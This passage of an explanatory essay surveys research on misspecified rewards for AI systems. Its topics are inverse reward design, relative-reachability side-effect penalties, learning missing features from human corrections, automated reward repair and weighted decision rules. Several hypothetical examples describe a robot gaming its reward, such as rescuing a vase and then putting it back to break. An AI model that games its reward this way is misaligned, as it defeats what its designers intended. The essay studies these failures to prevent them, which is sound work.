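Scrubbing has the better worst case, so the robot scrubs. But suppose the designer had also considered blasting and still set "clean" at 7. Because that reward makes the robot blast, the robot would infer that its designer doesn't much mind damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out more generally, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, that inverse reward design assumes the stated reward is correct in the training environment. It therefore helps with distinctions that first matter after training, but not with a cell that was already too coarse during training.

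Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. Its choices depend on which outcome is set to zero under each possible reward. In the table, that outcome is "do nothing". Moving the zero would not affect a robot that maximized expected reward. The robot's prior must also include a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* adds that the robot has to know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how it would behave under each.

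*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach but assumes that the true reward has at least a certain correlation with the proxy. It trains the system to do well under the worst reward that fits this assumption, which improved worst-case results in five environments. The designer still has to supply this minimum correlation, which is a fact about the true reward.

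### Penalizing side effects

Another approach is to discourage the robot from changing things that its task does not require it to change. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r − β × d,

where d measures how far the robot has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. A robot crossing a room will then take a slightly longer path to avoid a vase, but a robot making an omelet will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelet is large.

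The baseline can also create bad incentives. If it is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant will take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If it is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt will collect its reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But when a robot is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the robot would not be penalized for spilling it.

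For d, they propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each state:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(*b*, *s*) − R(*x*, *s*), 0), summed over all N states *s*.

R(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the robot can reach *s* from its current state *x*, and *b* is the baseline state. In small grid worlds, this worked better than checking only whether the robot could return to the baseline, which gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

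However, the average depends on how the designer divides the states. In this invented example, R is 1 if the robot can ever reach a state and 0 otherwise. The robot can move a vase or its pieces around, but can't repair a vase or remove a mark from the floor.

| What the states record | Number of states | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for marking the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor marked or not | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
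| Floor, and vase intact or broken | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, and which of 3 places an intact vase is in | 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Floor, vase intact or broken, and which of 9 places the pieces are in | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, breaking the vase is penalized more than marking the floor, and in the fourth it is penalized less, although the harm from each is unchanged. No choice of β can correct this, because β multiplies both penalties. In the first row, the robot can break the vase without penalty. The penalty can therefore protect something the reward leaves out only if the state description includes it.

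A related measure, *attainable utility*, replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions and averages the change in how much reward the robot could earn under each one. The penalty then depends on which reward functions are on the list. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would make the penalty less arbitrary, but the designer would again have to find out which states people care about.

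### Learning the missing distinction from corrections

People often notice that a robot is doing something wrong before they can name the distinction it is missing. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), when someone corrects the robot, it checks whether the features it already tracks could explain the correction. If they could, it adjusts their weights. If not, it asks the person to teach it a new feature, then uses the original correction to work out how much that feature matters. The check helps to distinguish wrong weights from a state description that is too coarse, because no change of weights can account for a feature the robot doesn't track.

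*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the teaching method. The person guides the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. This takes less data than demonstrating the whole task and having the robot infer the missing feature.

A robot cannot learn a feature that depends on something its inputs leave out. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a robot that should avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. An earlier method's inputs did not record whether a cup was open, so the robot learned the same rule for open and closed cups. Ngui and colleagues added such attributes to the inputs. Two of their models then made almost no errors with closed cups, but both tended to avoid too wide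 an area around the laptop.

Ngui and colleagues also let people edit the scene instead of moving the robot. If a cup stands next to the laptop, pulling the robot's arm away moves it away from both, so no model could infer from this which object mattered. When the person moved only the laptop and the robot repeated its motion, one model correctly learned which object mattered. The researchers made the corrections behind these results themselves, using a list of attributes they wrote by hand.

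*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for gaps before anyone corrects it. Suppose a person showing a robot how to carry coffee always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at many different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a policy does or does not optimize that feature. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulation, this recovered the true reward better than asking about random features. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after the robot explained what it was unsure about.

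This method needs a list of candidate features, and Merker and colleagues use a language model to judge which are likely to matter. It can find a feature that the person giving the demonstrations neglected, but not one that is missing from the list. Low variation in a feature normally indicates that the person was paying attention to it, so the method might also overlook a neglected feature that hardly varies because all the demonstrations took place in similar conditions.

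### Repairing a reward and refining an abstraction

Designers often fix a faulty reward by training a system, watching what it does and editing the reward by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process. Each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and an evaluator compares its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the reward. When the evaluator's judgment conflicts with the original reward, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behavior, because faulty rewards usually overvalue something.

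The method matched or beat every alternative in four test environments, including the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and it worked even with a random reference policy. However, simulated evaluators made the comparisons using the true reward, so apart from random errors they responded to every distinction that mattered. If a real evaluator missed the broken vase, their comparisons would not correct for it. In the diabetes environment, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

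Replacing the proxy in time would also help with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender. It did more good than harm until all four attributes reached 5, and a designer who noticed when this happened could then switch to a proxy that protects diversity and well-being.

Other work concerns when to split states during learning. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves that a system's error in estimating the best achievable value of a state is at most

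(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the system is from solving the coarse problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in where they lead. Rosas recommends starting with large cells and refining them once the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. If γ is 0.9, the learning error is 1 and the abstraction error is 0.2, then the bound is 12. When the learning error reaches 0.2, the bound is 4, and further practice with the same cells can reduce it only to 2.

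In small test problems, this rule gave nearly optimal results while ignoring much of the detail. But the abstraction error depends on the rewards the system receives. Like the earlier bounds on merging similar states, it leaves out any damage not reflected in those rewards, so the rule may never lead to splitting "clean".

### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, address a different fault, a list of states that may omit the true one. They give each state *s* a degree of membership μ(*s*), between 0 and 1, for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1. A climate planner could give a degree to each existing climate model without assuming that any of them is right.

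Dominitz and Manski use these degrees as weights in three familiar decision rules. Weighted expected welfare multiplies an action's welfare in each state by μ(*s*) and chooses the action with the largest total. Weighted maximin uses the same products but chooses the action with the largest minimum. Weighted minimax regret multiplies an action's shortfall from the best action in each state by μ(*s*) and chooses the action with the smallest maximum.

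They propose three tests for such rules:

- If one action is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in some, the rule must not rank it lower.
- States with zero membership must not affect the choice.
- If the rule chooses an action that is best in some state, raising that state's membership must not make the rule choose an action that is not best there.

Weighted expected welfare and weighted minimax regret pass all three. Weighted maximin can fail the second because a state with zero membership always has a product of 0. If all welfare numbers are positive, that 0 is the worst case for every action, so all actions tie.

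It can also fail the third. The failure occurs with these positive numbers, but it cannot occur with the negative numbers in Dominitz and Manski's example of it.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2 | 3 |
| Action B | 1.6 | 4 |

With both memberships at 0.5, the weighted minimum is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so the rule picks A, the best action in state 1. Raising state 1's membership to 1 changes the minimums to 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so the rule switches to B.

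None of the three tests concerns splitting a state, which can change what weighted expected welfare recommends. In Gustafsson's first table, option A yields 8 and 2 and option B yields 1 and 7. If both states have membership 1, the rule recommends A, which totals 10 to B's 8. If someone lists the second state twice and gives each copy membership 1, the rule recommends B, which totals 15 to A's 12. The designer can prevent this by dividing the original membership between the copies, but the theory doesn't require it. Weighted minimax regret, like the unweighted rule, doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for an AI system whose states may be split later.

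Dominitz and Manski add a *residual state* to allow for possibilities that nobody has listed. They assume only that the difference in welfare between two actions in that state lies within certain bounds. Suppose the cleaning robot's old model counts as a single listed state with membership 1, in which blasting beats scrubbing by 6.65 − 5.6 = 1.05. The residual state has membership 0.1, and in it scrubbing is better by between 0 and 30, so its weighted effect is between 0 and 3 in favor of scrubbing. Weighted expected welfare can't rank the two actions, because 1.05 lies inside that range. Weighted minimax regret favors scrubbing, because its largest weighted shortfall is 1.05, against 3 for blasting.

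This sensibly expresses caution about unfamiliar methods, but it addresses missing states more than merged ones. If "clean" is already listed with a welfare of 7, its degree of membership affects how much the 7 counts, but the 7 stays the same and the designer still can't see that "clean" includes cases with broken vases. The residual state helps only if the designer suspects that blasting may have unlisted consequences and can bound how bad they are.

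### The cost of information about fine states

No method can infer the value of a broken vase from an objective that leaves broken vases out. Methods that don't ask a person for this value rely on an assumption instead, such as the prior in inverse reward design, the list of states in a side-effect penalty or the bounds on the residual state. These assumptions can be as wrong as the original 7. They may also be harder to correct, because a designer can easily say how bad a broken vase is but may have no opinion about how many entries its pieces should take up in a list of states.

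Asking people takes time, but they may need to answer only once. Suppose the designer's effort in explaining how bad damage is equals a loss of 5 on the robot's utility scale. The expected gain from asking is 0.525 per room, so the robot should ask only if it will clean at least ten rooms. Refining the state description is therefore more worthwhile for an AI system that uses the same objective thousands of times than for the host of one party.

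The number of questions can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no distinctions divide a cell into 1,024 smaller ones. If the effects of the distinctions add up, the designer needs only eleven numbers, one for a starting case and one for each distinction. Many of the methods that learn from people make this kind of assumption. It fails when distinctions interact, as when the laptop matters only if the cup is open. The designer then has to notice the interaction and add it as a separate feature.

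Some information is impractical to collect because the harm is very rare, takes years to appear, or is beyond the evaluators' ability to recognize. The designer can then restrict the system to actions whose results people have already inspected. The cleaning robot would keep scrubbing and the vases would be fairly safe, but it would never try the new nozzle that makes blasting the better choice.
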